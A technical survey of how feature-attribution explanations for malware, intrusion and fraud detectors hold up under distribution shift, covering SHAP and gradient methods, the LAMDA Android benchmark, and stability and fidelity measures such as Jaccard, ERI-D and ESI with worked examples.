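# Explanations of Security Classifiers under Changing Data: Stability, Drift and Domain Adaptation

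## Security classifiers, feature attributions and distribution shift

A security classifier, or detector, is a machine-learning model that labels files, network connections or payments as malicious or benign, or scores how suspicious each one is. Most of these models are too large for a person to work out why they produced a given output, so developers add an explanation method. These methods usually produce a feature attribution, which is a set of numbers, one per input feature, measuring how much each feature contributed to that output.

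Detectors seldom keep working on the kind of data they were trained on. Attackers rewrite their tools, ordinary software gets new versions, and organisations install detectors trained on other networks. Whether an attribution is still useful then depends on whether it stays the same, whether it describes the model accurately, and whether the features it highlights are related to the attack. An attribution can meet some of these conditions and not others. Suppose a malware detector relies on the version of a software library because the malicious apps in its training data happened to be older. An attribution that highlights the library version every month is stable and describes the model accurately, but it does not help the analyst understand what the attacker did.

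### What a detector takes in

Much of the research on Android malware builds on Drebin, a detector that Arp and colleagues published in 2014. Drebin inspects an app's package without running it and collects eight kinds of strings. Four come from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its parts: hardware components, requested permissions, application components and filtered intents (the events to which the app responds). The other four come from the compiled code: restricted API calls, permissions that the code actually uses, suspicious API calls and network addresses. *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (Melis, Maiorca and colleagues, 2018) describes how each distinct string becomes one position in a long vector, with a 1 if the app contains the string and a 0 if it does not. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) gives a sample vector with a 0 for the permission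 SEND_SMS and a 1 for the API call getDeviceId. Drebin's linear classifier learns a weight for every position, sums the weights of the strings present in an app, adds a constant, and labels the app as malware if the total is zero or more.

These vectors are very large and mostly zeros, and they grow as the Android ecosystem grows. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) reports about 535,000 distinct features in the original Drebin data and three million in a newer collection of apps.

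Intrusion detectors usually take flow statistics as input. A flow is the record of one connection between two machines, including its duration, the number of packets and bytes sent each way, and the ports and protocol used. Fraud detectors take transactions, with amounts, times, card and device details, and summaries of past behaviour. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) uses 376 features per payment from IEEE-CIS, a public fraud dataset. Attributions are harder to define for network and payment data than for app features, because zero clearly means absence for an Android permission, while a flow of zero seconds and zero bytes is itself a strange event.

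### What an analyst does with an explanation

In a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems, analysts take alerts from a queue and decide what each one is. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), based on research inside such a centre, found this triage frequent, repetitive and strongly dependent on local practice. Analysts gathered evidence from several separate systems, and the final decision still depended on their knowledge of their own organisation. The test tasks in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) illustrate the information analysts work with: a timestamp, source and destination addresses, related events, a risk score for the machine, and a reference to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Participants used this information to choose between real threat, benign anomaly and false positive.

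An attribution shows analysts which evidence influenced the model's prediction. In the intrusion-alert study *ContextBuddy* (2025), participants could see how far each feature pushed the model towards or away from each class before they chose a class and rated their confidence. Fraud analysts do comparable work. In interviews for *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), they described piecing together a transaction from the customer's details and the card's history. One found explanations helpful for locating data that deserved a second look. Another double-checked every explanation, but expected to work faster if their trust in the explanations grew over time. Such trust becomes a risk when the data change, because an analyst who developed it on last year's data will still apply it to this year's alerts.

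Developers use attributions for a different reason. *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (2022) gives the example of a developer checking whether a malware classifier relies on relevant or spurious features. Both uses are difficult in practice. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists the most persistent obstacles as weak integration with analysts' tools, explanation formats that do not match security concepts, and the computation needed during a live investigation.

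### The Shapley formula

The most common attributions in this field are SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. They belong to a family in which the attributions add up to the output:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for the input $x$, $M$ is the number of features, $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and $\phi_0$ is the base value, which is the model's average output. The attributions divide the difference between $f(x)$ and $\phi_0$ among the features. Feature $i$ raises the score if $\phi_i$ is positive and lowers it if $\phi_i$ is negative.

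How to share out the gap is an old problem in game theory, where Lloyd Shapley in 1953 asked how players who earn a payoff together should divide it. His answer, with features as the players, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $M$ features, and $S$ runs over every group of features that leaves out $i$, including the empty group. $|S|$ is the number of features in the group. $v(S)$ is the expected output of the model when only the features in $S$ have the values of the input at hand and the rest are unknown. The bracket is the change in the expected output when feature $i$ also becomes known. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that, if the features become known one at a time in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the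 features in $S$ become known before $i$. The Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when $i$ becomes known, taken over all orders.

A small invented detector shows the arithmetic. It has two features, the permission to send text messages and the permission to read contacts, and it outputs 80 if an app has both and 0 otherwise. Among the apps used for comparison, half have each permission, independently of the other, so a quarter have both and the average output is 20. An app with both permissions scores 80, which leaves 60 points to share. If the text-message permission arrives first, the expected output rises from 20 to 40; if it arrives second, from 40 to 80. The average of 20 and 40 is 30. By symmetry the contacts permission gets 30 too. (Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use the same function, with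 fever and cough in place of the permissions.)

The attributions depend on the comparison apps, called the background data, as much as on the model. Suppose nine out of ten of these apps can read contacts, while half still have the text-message permission. The average output is then 36, which leaves 44 points to divide between the two permissions. The same steps give 38 points to the text-message permission and 6 to the contacts permission. The app and the detector have not changed, but access to contacts distinguishes an app much less when nearly all the comparison apps have it.

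Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley formula is the only additive attribution with three desirable properties. The attributions must sum to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature whose effect grows when the model changes must not lose attribution. The theorem applies only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be unknown, which determines $v(S)$. Of the two main readings, the conditional one averages over inputs that agree with the known features, while the interventional one fills in the unknown features with values from the background data, even if the result is unrealistic. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only if the features are mutually independent. Drebin's features are plainly not independent. For example, SEND_SMS appears once as a permission the app requests and once as a permission its code uses. Replacing one of these without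 the other can produce an app that uses a permission it never requested, and the model has probably had little or no training on such apps.

### Four ways to get the numbers

The exact formula requires the model's expected output for all $2^M$ subsets of the $M$ features, which is impractical to compute for more than a few dozen features. Common methods avoid this computation in different ways.

**KernelSHAP**, from Lundberg and Lee, works for any model that one can query. It draws many on/off patterns over the features. For each pattern it keeps the input's values where the pattern is on, fills in background values where it is off, and records the model's average output. It then fits a linear regression from patterns to outputs, whose coefficients are the attributions. The trick lies in the regression weights. A pattern with $k$ features switched on gets the weight

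$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

which is large when almost all or almost no features are on. With these weights, and with every pattern in the regression, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In practice the method uses a sample of patterns and a sample of background data, so two runs on the same alert can give somewhat different numbers.

**TreeSHAP**, from Lundberg, Erion and Lee, explains models built from decision trees, such as the LightGBM, XGBoost and random forest models that many detectors use. To find the expected output for a group $S$ of features, it goes down each tree. At a split on a feature in $S$, it follows the input's value. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training samples that went that way. By tracking all groups at once, it computes exact values in time that grows with the square of the tree's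 depth, while the time for the direct calculation grows exponentially with the number of features. The paper reports 0.08 seconds for an explanation of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features. The sample counts stored in the trees serve as the background data, so a user who supplies none is still comparing the input with the training set. A second, interventional version takes an explicit reference dataset and gives different values when features are correlated.

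**Integrated Gradients** is a method for neural networks and other differentiable models, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a single input that stands for the absence of information. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, adds up the gradient with respect to each feature along the way, and multiplies by the distance that the feature travelled:

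$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral. The attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. The method integrates gradients along this path because the gradient at the input alone can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, although the variable accounts for the whole output.

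The baseline has the same role as background data in SHAP. Sarpong and Commey illustrate its effect with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives an attribution of one half. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature receives zero and the second receives one. Both sets of attributions are correct relative to their baselines.

**Gradient×Input** requires the least computation of the four. It multiplies each feature's value by the gradient at the input, $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$, so like the plain gradient it can miss important features where the model's output is flat. Melis and colleagues chose it for Android malware because a plain gradient tends to list many features that the app does not contain, whereas the product gives every absent feature a score of zero. For Drebin's linear classifier, it reduces to the weights of the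 strings present. Their random forest has no gradient, so they trained a smooth substitute model on its predictions and explained that instead.

The choice of method can change an explanation substantially even for a linear model. If the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value in such a model is its weight times the difference between its value and its background average. Melis and colleagues describe a benign app that the linear classifier mistook for malware. Under Gradient×Input, SEND_SMS holds 26.89% of the total relevance and points towards malware, while LAUNCHER, the manifest entry for the screen that opens when the user starts the app, holds 15.40% and points towards benign. About 96% of all apps in the dataset have a LAUNCHER entry, so SHAP with that dataset as background would multiply its weight by roughly 0.04, whereas Gradient×Input multiplies it by 1. About 5% of the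 apps request SEND_SMS, so its SHAP factor would be 0.95. LAUNCHER would shrink from more than half the size of SEND_SMS to about 2% of it. An analyst who switched from one method to the other would see a prominent reason nearly vanish even though the malware had not changed.

### One alert or many

The explanations discussed so far are local, meaning that each explains a single output. To learn what a detector relies on in general, researchers average local explanations over many samples. Melis and colleagues average the signed relevances separately for benign and malicious apps. Lundberg, Erion and Lee average the absolute SHAP values so that positive and negative contributions do not cancel. SAGE, another global measure, applies the Shapley formula to the model's predictive performance rather than its output, so it needs true labels.

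Averaging feature relevance over many apps can hide the features that matter most in a given alert. In one malicious app from the SmsWatcher family, three component names with the author's own prefix each carry 9.72% of the relevance, close to 30% together. These names occur in 0.04% of the malware in the dataset and in practically none of the benign apps, so they nearly disappear in an average over all malware. Yet they are the best lead for an analyst examining that app. A global feature ranking can also look the same from year to year while the explanations of individual alerts change considerably.

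### Kinds of distribution shift

A detector learns from pairs of an input $X$ and a label $Y$, malicious or benign. The pairs follow a joint probability distribution, which factors into $P(X)$, how common each kind of input is, and $P(Y|X)$, how likely an input of that kind is to be malicious. Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of the training data and that of the data the detector is later used on.

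Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. When Google adds an interface to Android and ordinary developers and malware authors both take it up, the vectors change, but an app that steals messages is as malicious as before. For payments, Ozechi compared four later periods with the training period of the IEEE-CIS data and found that between 53.7% and 70.2% of the features had a significantly different distribution. A test for a change in P(Y|X) found nothing. (It checked whether knowing the fraud label helps a second model tell old transactions from new ones. With over 95% of labels saying "legitimate", the label has little room to help, so a modest change might escape such a test.)

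Label shift is a change in P(Y), the share of malicious cases, while the distribution of features within each class stays the same. In Ozechi's four periods, the fraud rate was 4.32%, 3.49%, 3.13% and then 3.75%, which Ozechi calls a moderate label shift.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of a label given an input. In the Drebin data, 53.89% of malware and 3.19% of benign apps request the SEND_SMS permission, so an app that requests it has a 44% chance of being malicious. If malware authors stopped using text messages to make money, and their apps requested the permission only as often as benign apps do, that chance would fall to about 4%, the share of malware in the whole dataset. A detector with the old weights would still treat the permission as a sign of malware, and the permission would still appear in its explanations.

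These cases can overlap in a data stream. Concept drift of the SEND_SMS kind also changes how often the permission occurs, so P(X) changes along with P(Y|X). Label shift can change P(Y|X) too. Suppose a pattern appears in half of all frauds and in 1% of legitimate payments. The probability that a payment with this pattern is fraudulent is 69% at a fraud rate of 4.32% and 62% at a rate of 3.13%, even if fraudsters' methods stay the same.

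Many security papers use "concept drift" for all of the above. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) describes it as gradual shifts in the feature distribution, which on the definitions here is covariate shift at least as much as concept drift. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for any change in the joint distribution, then distinguishes "real" drift, in P(Y|X), from "virtual" drift, in P(X). When a paper claims that explanations survive or do not survive concept drift, readers have to check which kind of change the experiment contained.

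### Source and target domains

Distribution shift can occur between places as well as over time. A vendor may train an intrusion detector on labelled traffic from a test network and sell it to a bank, where the services and traffic volumes are different and the recording software may compute flow statistics differently. The test network is the source domain, where the detector was trained, and the bank is the target domain, where it is used. Domain adaptation means changing the model or its inputs so that what the model learned in the source domain works in the target domain. The target domain typically has plenty of data but few labels, because someone would have to investigate each connection to label it. A later year can also be a target domain, with the training years as the source.

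### How large the shifts get: LAMDA

For the Android benchmark LAMDA, Haque and colleagues collected just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, and extracted Drebin features. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as benign if none did, and they discarded the rest. They kept the 4,561 of 9.69 million raw features that varied enough between apps. They then trained four standard classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, held back the last month of each year to test them under normal conditions, and tested the unchanged models on later years. The table gives the results for LightGBM in per cent. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of malware the detector catches; 100 is perfect.

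| Test data | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.49 ± 0.17 | 1.74 | 2.69 |
| 2016–2017 | 59.48 ± 28.20 | 50.51 | 1.85 |
| 2018–2025 | 47.24 ± 27.33 | 64.10 | 1.30 |

The other three classifiers did about as badly, with F1 between 41.86% and 47.59% on the latest period. The large ± values cover five runs and all the years in each table row, and F1 varied widely between years. It dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat in 2019–2022 and dropped again from 2023 to 2024.

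Some of the drop in F1 could come from the mix of apps. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps but found too little malware for 2017 and for 2023 to 2025, and F1 tends to fall when malware gets rarer, even if the detector works as well as before. But the share of malware missed does not depend on the mix, and it rose from under 2% to 64%. The size of the drop also depends on the dataset. On API Graph, an older Android collection, LightGBM trained on apps from 2012 scored 85.95% for 2013, 66.77% for 2014 and 68.20% for 2015–2018.

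Haque and colleagues also computed SHAP values month by month on LAMDA and found large changes in which features ranked highest. An analyst who saw only such a detector's alerts would notice little of its decline, because false alarms became rarer. Missed malware raises no alert and so gets no explanation. At a miss rate of 64%, the analyst would see explanations for about one malicious app in three.

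## What makes an explanation reliable when the data change

Haque and colleagues found that SHAP rankings on LAMDA changed considerably from month to month. Whether that is a problem depends on what one expects of an explanation. Explanation stability is how similar attributions remain across small input changes, time periods, domains or model versions. Explanation fidelity is how well an explanation describes what the model's output depends on. Semantic correctness is whether the features in an explanation match how the attack works. Stability can be measured by comparing two explanations. Measuring fidelity also requires access to the model, and judging semantic correctness requires knowledge of attacks from outside the model and its training data.

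### Where the three come apart

An explanation can be stable and still be wrong about the model. For example, a vendor might save computation by averaging SHAP values over the training data once and showing the same ranking with every alert. For the SmsWatcher app described earlier, that ranking would leave out the three component names that carried almost 30% of the relevance. A subtler version of this problem can arise with substitute models, such as the smooth model that Melis and colleagues used to explain their random forest. If a developer retrains the forest but not the substitute, the explanations stay the same and describe the old forest.

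The opposite case is an explanation that changes because it should. Imagine that malware authors give up text-message fraud and start reading passwords off the screen through Android's accessibility functions. The developer retrains the detector, which now puts most of its weight on the accessibility permission, and SEND_SMS drops out of the top features. Any stability measure will report a large change, but the new explanation describes the new model correctly, and the analyst needs to see it. (Retraining is only one cause of such changes; the next section covers the others.)

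Faithful explanations can also look absurd, and they are often most useful when they do. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) describes work by Drichel and colleagues on classifiers that recognise the machine-generated domain names botnets use to contact their controllers. Gradient-based explanations exposed a bias in a classifier, and its performance fell once the researchers removed the bias, as one would expect if a shortcut feature had inflated the earlier results. The explanations scored badly on semantic correctness because the classifier did, and a method that listed only plausible features would have hidden the fault. An unfaithful but plausible explanation is therefore probably the most dangerous kind, because an analyst who sees packet rates listed for a flood attack has no reason to suspect that the detector relied on a port number instead.

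### Measuring how far an explanation has moved

In an invented intrusion alert with five features, the attributions are 5 for packet rate, 4 for bytes sent, 3 for duration, 2 for packet size and 1 for time to live (a counter that limits how many routers a packet may pass through). In a later explanation, duration and packet size swap values, so the attributions become 5, 4, 2, 3 and 1.

Jaccard similarity compares the sets $A$ and $B$ of the $k$ highest-ranked features:

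$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

With $k = 3$, the two explanations share packet rate and bytes sent, and together they contain four different features, so $J = 2/4 = 0.5$. The measure doesn't account for the order of the top three features or for any features ranked below them.

Spearman correlation compares the complete rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$ and there are $M$ features without ties, then

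$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{M(M^2-1)}$$

Two features moved by one place each, which gives a Spearman correlation of $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Kendall correlation is the number of feature pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. Of the ten pairs, nine kept their order and one reversed, so $\tau = (9-1)/10 = 0.8$. Both correlations run from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. When there are hundreds of features, most have negligible attributions, and random changes in their order can lower both correlations even if the important features stay in place.

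Cosine similarity treats the attributions as two vectors $a$ and $b$ and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

In the example this is $54/55 = 0.98$. Large attributions dominate the result, and multiplying all attributions by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. Normalised L1 change divides the sum of the absolute differences by a total, here the sum of the absolute attributions in the old explanation. That gives $2/15 = 0.13$, where 0 means no change.

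The same pair of explanations therefore counts as half changed or almost identical, depending on the measure. Changing the original five numbers in other ways makes the measures disagree in other ways. The Jaccard, Spearman and Kendall values in the table use features ranked by absolute value, as is common.

| Change | Top-3 Jaccard | Spearman | Kendall | Cosine | Normalised L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
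| Duration and packet size swap values | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| All five values halve | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Packet rate goes from 5 to −5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

The last row matters most to an analyst because the main reason for the alarm has become the main reason against it. Three of the five measures do not detect this change.

### Testing an explanation against the model

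None of these measures involves the model's behaviour, so none can detect an unfaithful explanation. The usual fidelity test replaces the $k$ highest-ranked features with values from the background data and records how far the score falls. Suppose an alert scores 0.92 and replacing its top three features lowers the score to 0.35, a drop of 0.57. Interpreting that drop requires a random-feature control, which repeatedly replaces three randomly chosen features and averages the drops. If the average is 0.10, the explanation has identified features that matter to this output. If it is 0.50, replacing almost any three features lowers the score substantially, and the explanation is barely better than a random selection.

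Redundant features can make the test fail in the other direction, by missing features that matter. For example, a detector might raise an alarm if an app either requests SEND_SMS or uses it in its code. If an app does both, replacing only one of these two features doesn't change the output, even though the output depends on nothing else. The input with the replaced feature may also be unrealistic, as with interventional SHAP values.

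Some researchers delete a feature and retrain the model, which tests whether a detector needs the feature rather than whether the original model used it. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) trained detectors on CICIoT2023, a public collection of traffic from internet-connected devices. XGBoost's built-in importance measure was heavily concentrated on one feature, Number, whose median is 10 in benign traffic and 100 in attacks. Retraining XGBoost without Number changed F1 from 0.985597 to 0.985574, so other features evidently carry the same information. The original model may still have used Number for nearly every decision, and only a replacement test on that model could show whether it did. This matters because medians of exactly 10 and 100 look more like a setting in the software that cut the traffic into records than like attacker behaviour, although Tolay's audit leaves the question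 of leakage open.

### Noise floors and chance agreement

The noise floor is how much attributions differ when only the random sampling in a method such as KernelSHAP changes. If repeated runs on unchanged alerts have an average top-five Jaccard similarity of 0.80, a similarity of 0.78 between January and June is almost no evidence of drift, but 0.40 is substantial evidence. For monthly averages, the choice of alerts also adds sampling noise. Randomly splitting January's alerts into two halves and comparing their averages gives one estimate of this noise.

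The noise floor can be zero. Tolay computed one set of TreeSHAP comparisons twice and got identical values on every measure, which is what an exact method should give on a fixed model. A zero floor rules out sampling as the cause of a difference, but the difference may still be unimportant.

Similarity measures also need a random-feature control, because two unrelated lists overlap by chance. Two lists of five features drawn at random from 39 have an expected Jaccard similarity of about 0.08. With only ten features to draw from, it is about 0.35. A similarity of 0.35 between two periods would therefore be clear evidence of shared content for a detector with 39 features but no evidence for one with ten. A stability figure means little without both this control, which gives the lowest similarity one could expect, and the noise floor, which gives the highest.

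### ERI-D, a stability score for changing data

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a family of scores called the Explanation Reliability Index, or ERI. Each member covers one kind of change, such as input noise, duplicated features or a new training checkpoint. ERI-D is for distribution shift. Let $P$ be the input distribution before the shift, $P'$ the distribution after it, and $E(x)$ the vector of attributions for input $x$. Then

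$$\Delta_D = d\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[E(x)],\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P'}[E(x)]\bigr), \qquad \text{ERI-D} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta_D}$$

where $d$ is a distance between attribution vectors. The score is 1 if the average explanation stays the same and approaches 0 as it moves away.

Sengupta and colleagues also give a bound on this drift. It assumes that the explainer is Lipschitz, meaning that there is a constant $L$ such that the explanations of any two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. It measures the shift by the Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1(P, P')$, which is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the old inputs to turn their distribution into the new one. The bound is

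$$\Delta_D \le L \cdot W_1(P, P')$$

Each old input can be paired with the point it moves to. The two explanations in each pair differ by at most $L$ times the distance moved, so the average explanations before and after the change differ by at most $L$ times the average distance moved. If $L = 2$ and the inputs move by 0.1 on average, the average explanation moves by at most 0.2, and ERI-D is at least $1/1.2 = 0.83$.

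The assumption fails for many security detectors. A decision tree only compares features with thresholds, so TreeSHAP values stay the same until an input crosses a threshold, when they can jump by a fixed amount however small the change in the input. No finite $L$ can bound such a jump. The bound also treats $E$ as one fixed function, so it does not apply if the developer retrains the model or refreshes the background data, which are common responses to drift.

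ERI-D compares averages, so it misses changes that cancel. If the attribution for packet rate rises by two points in half of the alerts and falls by two in the other half, ERI-D is still 1. ERI-D also depends on the units of the attributions. In the five-feature example, if the two explanations are averages for two months and the distance is the sum of absolute differences, the drift is 2 and ERI-D is 0.33. Dividing the same scores by 100 raises ERI-D to 0.98. A threshold such as "above 0.9 is reliable" is therefore meaningless unless everyone uses the same scale.

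The evidence for the ERI family comes from outside security. The main experiments used brain recordings, movement sensors, Norwegian electricity demand and images, and they tested the other members of the family, not ERI-D. They do show why the random control matters. On the brain recordings, the average drift between successive time steps was 0.0042 for random attributions and 0.0121 for SHAP, so by this measure random numbers were the more stable explanation. (One of the published SHAP drifts is negative, at −0.2885, which is impossible for a distance and suggests some caution with the table as a whole.)

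### Should a reliability score penalise change?

An explainer that returns the same numbers for every input has an ERI of 1. A score like this seems to reward explanations for ignoring the data, and it would give a lower score to the retrained Android detector above for correctly dropping SEND_SMS. Sengupta and colleagues raise the case of the constant explainer themselves and answer that reliability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. They suggest combining ERI with a check that the explanation is not trivial.

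That deals with the constant explainer but not really with correct change, and one of their own experiments makes it hard to accept that stability is "necessary". They scored explainers on stability between time steps and on usefulness, measured by how well a simple model predicts from the top-ranked features. The constant explainer scored 1.00 for stability but had an $R^2$ of about zero. Gradient×Input had the highest $R^2$ of the explainers compared, 0.87, and the lowest stability, 0.21.

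A better reply is that ERI covers only small, non-adversarial changes and, for retraining, only updates that barely alter the model's predictions. Under those conditions the reasons for an output should mostly stay the same, so a large change in the explanation needs to be explained. Sengupta and colleagues accept that explanations of data over time may change abruptly when the underlying process does. On this reading, a low score is a reason to investigate and does not by itself show that the explanation is unreliable. But someone must know beforehand that the change was small, and this is often in doubt when attackers are involved.

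Fidelity tests can show whether an explanation changed because the model did, which no stability score can show, however it is defined. If replacing the old top features no longer affects the new model's score but replacing the new ones does, the explanation changed correctly. If the old features still matter as much as before, the explainer has drifted while the model has not.

### Small changes that leave the prediction alone

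Measuring how much explanations move when the data barely change gives a baseline for judging how they respond to a year of drift. Tolay took 100 records from CICIoT2023, half benign and half attacks, and made ten slightly altered copies of each. The alterations changed nine traffic statistics, such as packet rate and average packet size, typically by 1% of the feature's interquartile range (the span that contains the middle half of its values). Tolay kept up to five copies per record on which the detector gave the same label and its confidence changed by at most 0.05, then compared their TreeSHAP values with those of the original record.

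Copies of the same record are not independent observations, so Tolay averaged over each record's copies and then computed 95% confidence intervals (in brackets) by resampling the records. Jaccard similarity compares the top five features.

| Detector | Jaccard | Spearman | Cosine | Normalised L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.87 [0.85, 0.89] | 0.98 [0.98, 0.98] | 0.95 [0.94, 0.97] | 0.16 [0.13, 0.20] |
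| Random forest | 0.89 [0.86, 0.91] | 0.98 [0.98, 0.99] | 0.97 [0.96, 0.98] | 0.10 [0.08, 0.11] |
| XGBoost | 0.78 [0.76, 0.80] | 0.96 [0.96, 0.97] | 0.95 [0.95, 0.96] | 0.19 [0.17, 0.21] |

These explanations are stable by most standards, and their similarity is far above chance for 39 features. Still, the median Jaccard similarity for XGBoost was 0.67, which means that one of the top five features was typically replaced. An analyst who reads only the top five would notice this change, but a researcher who reported only the cosine similarity would miss it. Doubling the alterations to 2% lowered XGBoost's average Jaccard similarity to 0.75, and halving them raised it to 0.82.

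The changes were skewed. For the decision tree, the median L1 change over all pairs was 0.04, much lower than the average of 0.16 in the table. Most explanations hardly moved and some moved a lot, as one would expect if only some of the copies crossed an important threshold. Explanations of attacks, which analysts most need to read, had less stable magnitudes than explanations of benign traffic. The decision tree's average L1 change was 0.28 for attacks and 0.05 for benign records, and the other two detectors showed the same tendency.

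This experiment may be most useful to drift research as a baseline. If a study compares individual XGBoost alerts from two periods and reports a top-five Jaccard similarity near 0.78, it has found no more change than tiny alterations to a single record can cause. The baseline is rough because it comes from one dataset and because the nine altered features include both the standard deviation and the variance, which cannot vary independently in real traffic. The random forest's explanations were more stable but took longer to compute. TreeSHAP needed 701 seconds to explain 5,000 records for the random forest and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost.

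In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) studied deliberate alterations, of the kind an attacker might make, on four datasets of phishing addresses and network traffic. One of their methods hardly worked against XGBoost. On the phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy averaged 98.0% across alterations of increasing size, compared with 98.1% on the original inputs, but the SHAP values still changed. An attack that fails to evade the detector can therefore still change the explanation the analyst reads.

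To summarise that movement in one number, Rajhans and Khawarev define an Explainability Stability Index, or ESI. Let $\bar{D}(\varepsilon)$ be the average absolute change in SHAP values under alterations of size $\varepsilon$, up to a maximum $\varepsilon_{\max}$. Then

$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar{D}(\varepsilon)}{\bar{D}(\varepsilon_{\max})}\, d\varepsilon$$

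On the phishing data, ESI was 0.11 for XGBoost and 0.29 for a random forest. ESI divides the drift by its own maximum, so it describes the shape of the drift curve regardless of its height. The lower score therefore does not show that XGBoost's explanations changed more. For example, a model whose attributions shift by 0.01 at the slightest alteration and then stay there has an ESI close to 0. A model whose attributions shift steadily up to 1 has an ESI of 0.5 and appears more stable, even though its attributions shift a hundred times as far.

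In Rajhans and Khawarev's study, a stronger kind of alteration to HIKARI-2021, a dataset of encrypted traffic, changed XGBoost's SHAP values by about 0.06 to 0.10 per feature and the forest's by about 0.01, yet XGBoost had the better ESI, at 0.18 against 0.09. They call this reversal an artefact of the normalisation and advise reading ESI together with absolute drift. Even the absolute figures are not strictly comparable, because TreeSHAP expressed XGBoost's attributions in log-odds and the forest's in probabilities.

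Sampling noise is also considerable. The comparison with weak alterations was repeated under five random seeds, which also changed the training data and the test examples. The forest had the higher ESI in all five runs on one dataset, in four on two others and in three on the last, where the average gap was 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.082. Tolay's measurements, which are not affected by this normalisation, also favour the forest, with less turnover in its top features than in XGBoost's. These results give some support to the idea that boosted trees have more fragile explanations, but ESI alone would not establish it.

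### Whether the features match the attack

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani compared SHAP with VoTE-XAI, a method that Törnblom and colleagues developed for tree ensembles. VoTE-XAI finds minimal sets of feature values that guarantee the prediction. It starts with all of an alert's feature values and tries dropping them one at a time, restoring a value only if the label could change when that feature varies. For the invented Android detector that requires both permissions, the only minimal set contains both, but if either permission is enough, an app with both has two minimal sets of one permission each.

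The comparison used 268 attacks that an XGBoost detector had correctly detected across three datasets of attacks on 5G mobile networks, with 92, 478 and 83 features. VoTE-XAI gave shorter explanations. On the dataset with 92 features, its minimal sets had 6 to 15 features, while SHAP gave positive values to 20 to 25. Part of that gap arises because Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani counted every feature with a positive SHAP value, however small.

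They also report that VoTE-XAI was more stable within each type of attack, but they measured the two methods differently. For SHAP they used the spread of a feature's values, and for VoTE-XAI the percentage of minimal sets that included the feature. In one kind of flood attack, the SHAP value of mean packet size had a wide spread, from 1.05 to 8.28, but it was positive in every alert. Counting appearances, as they did for VoTE-XAI, would therefore have put the feature at 100%. Testing the claim about stability requires using the same measure for both methods.

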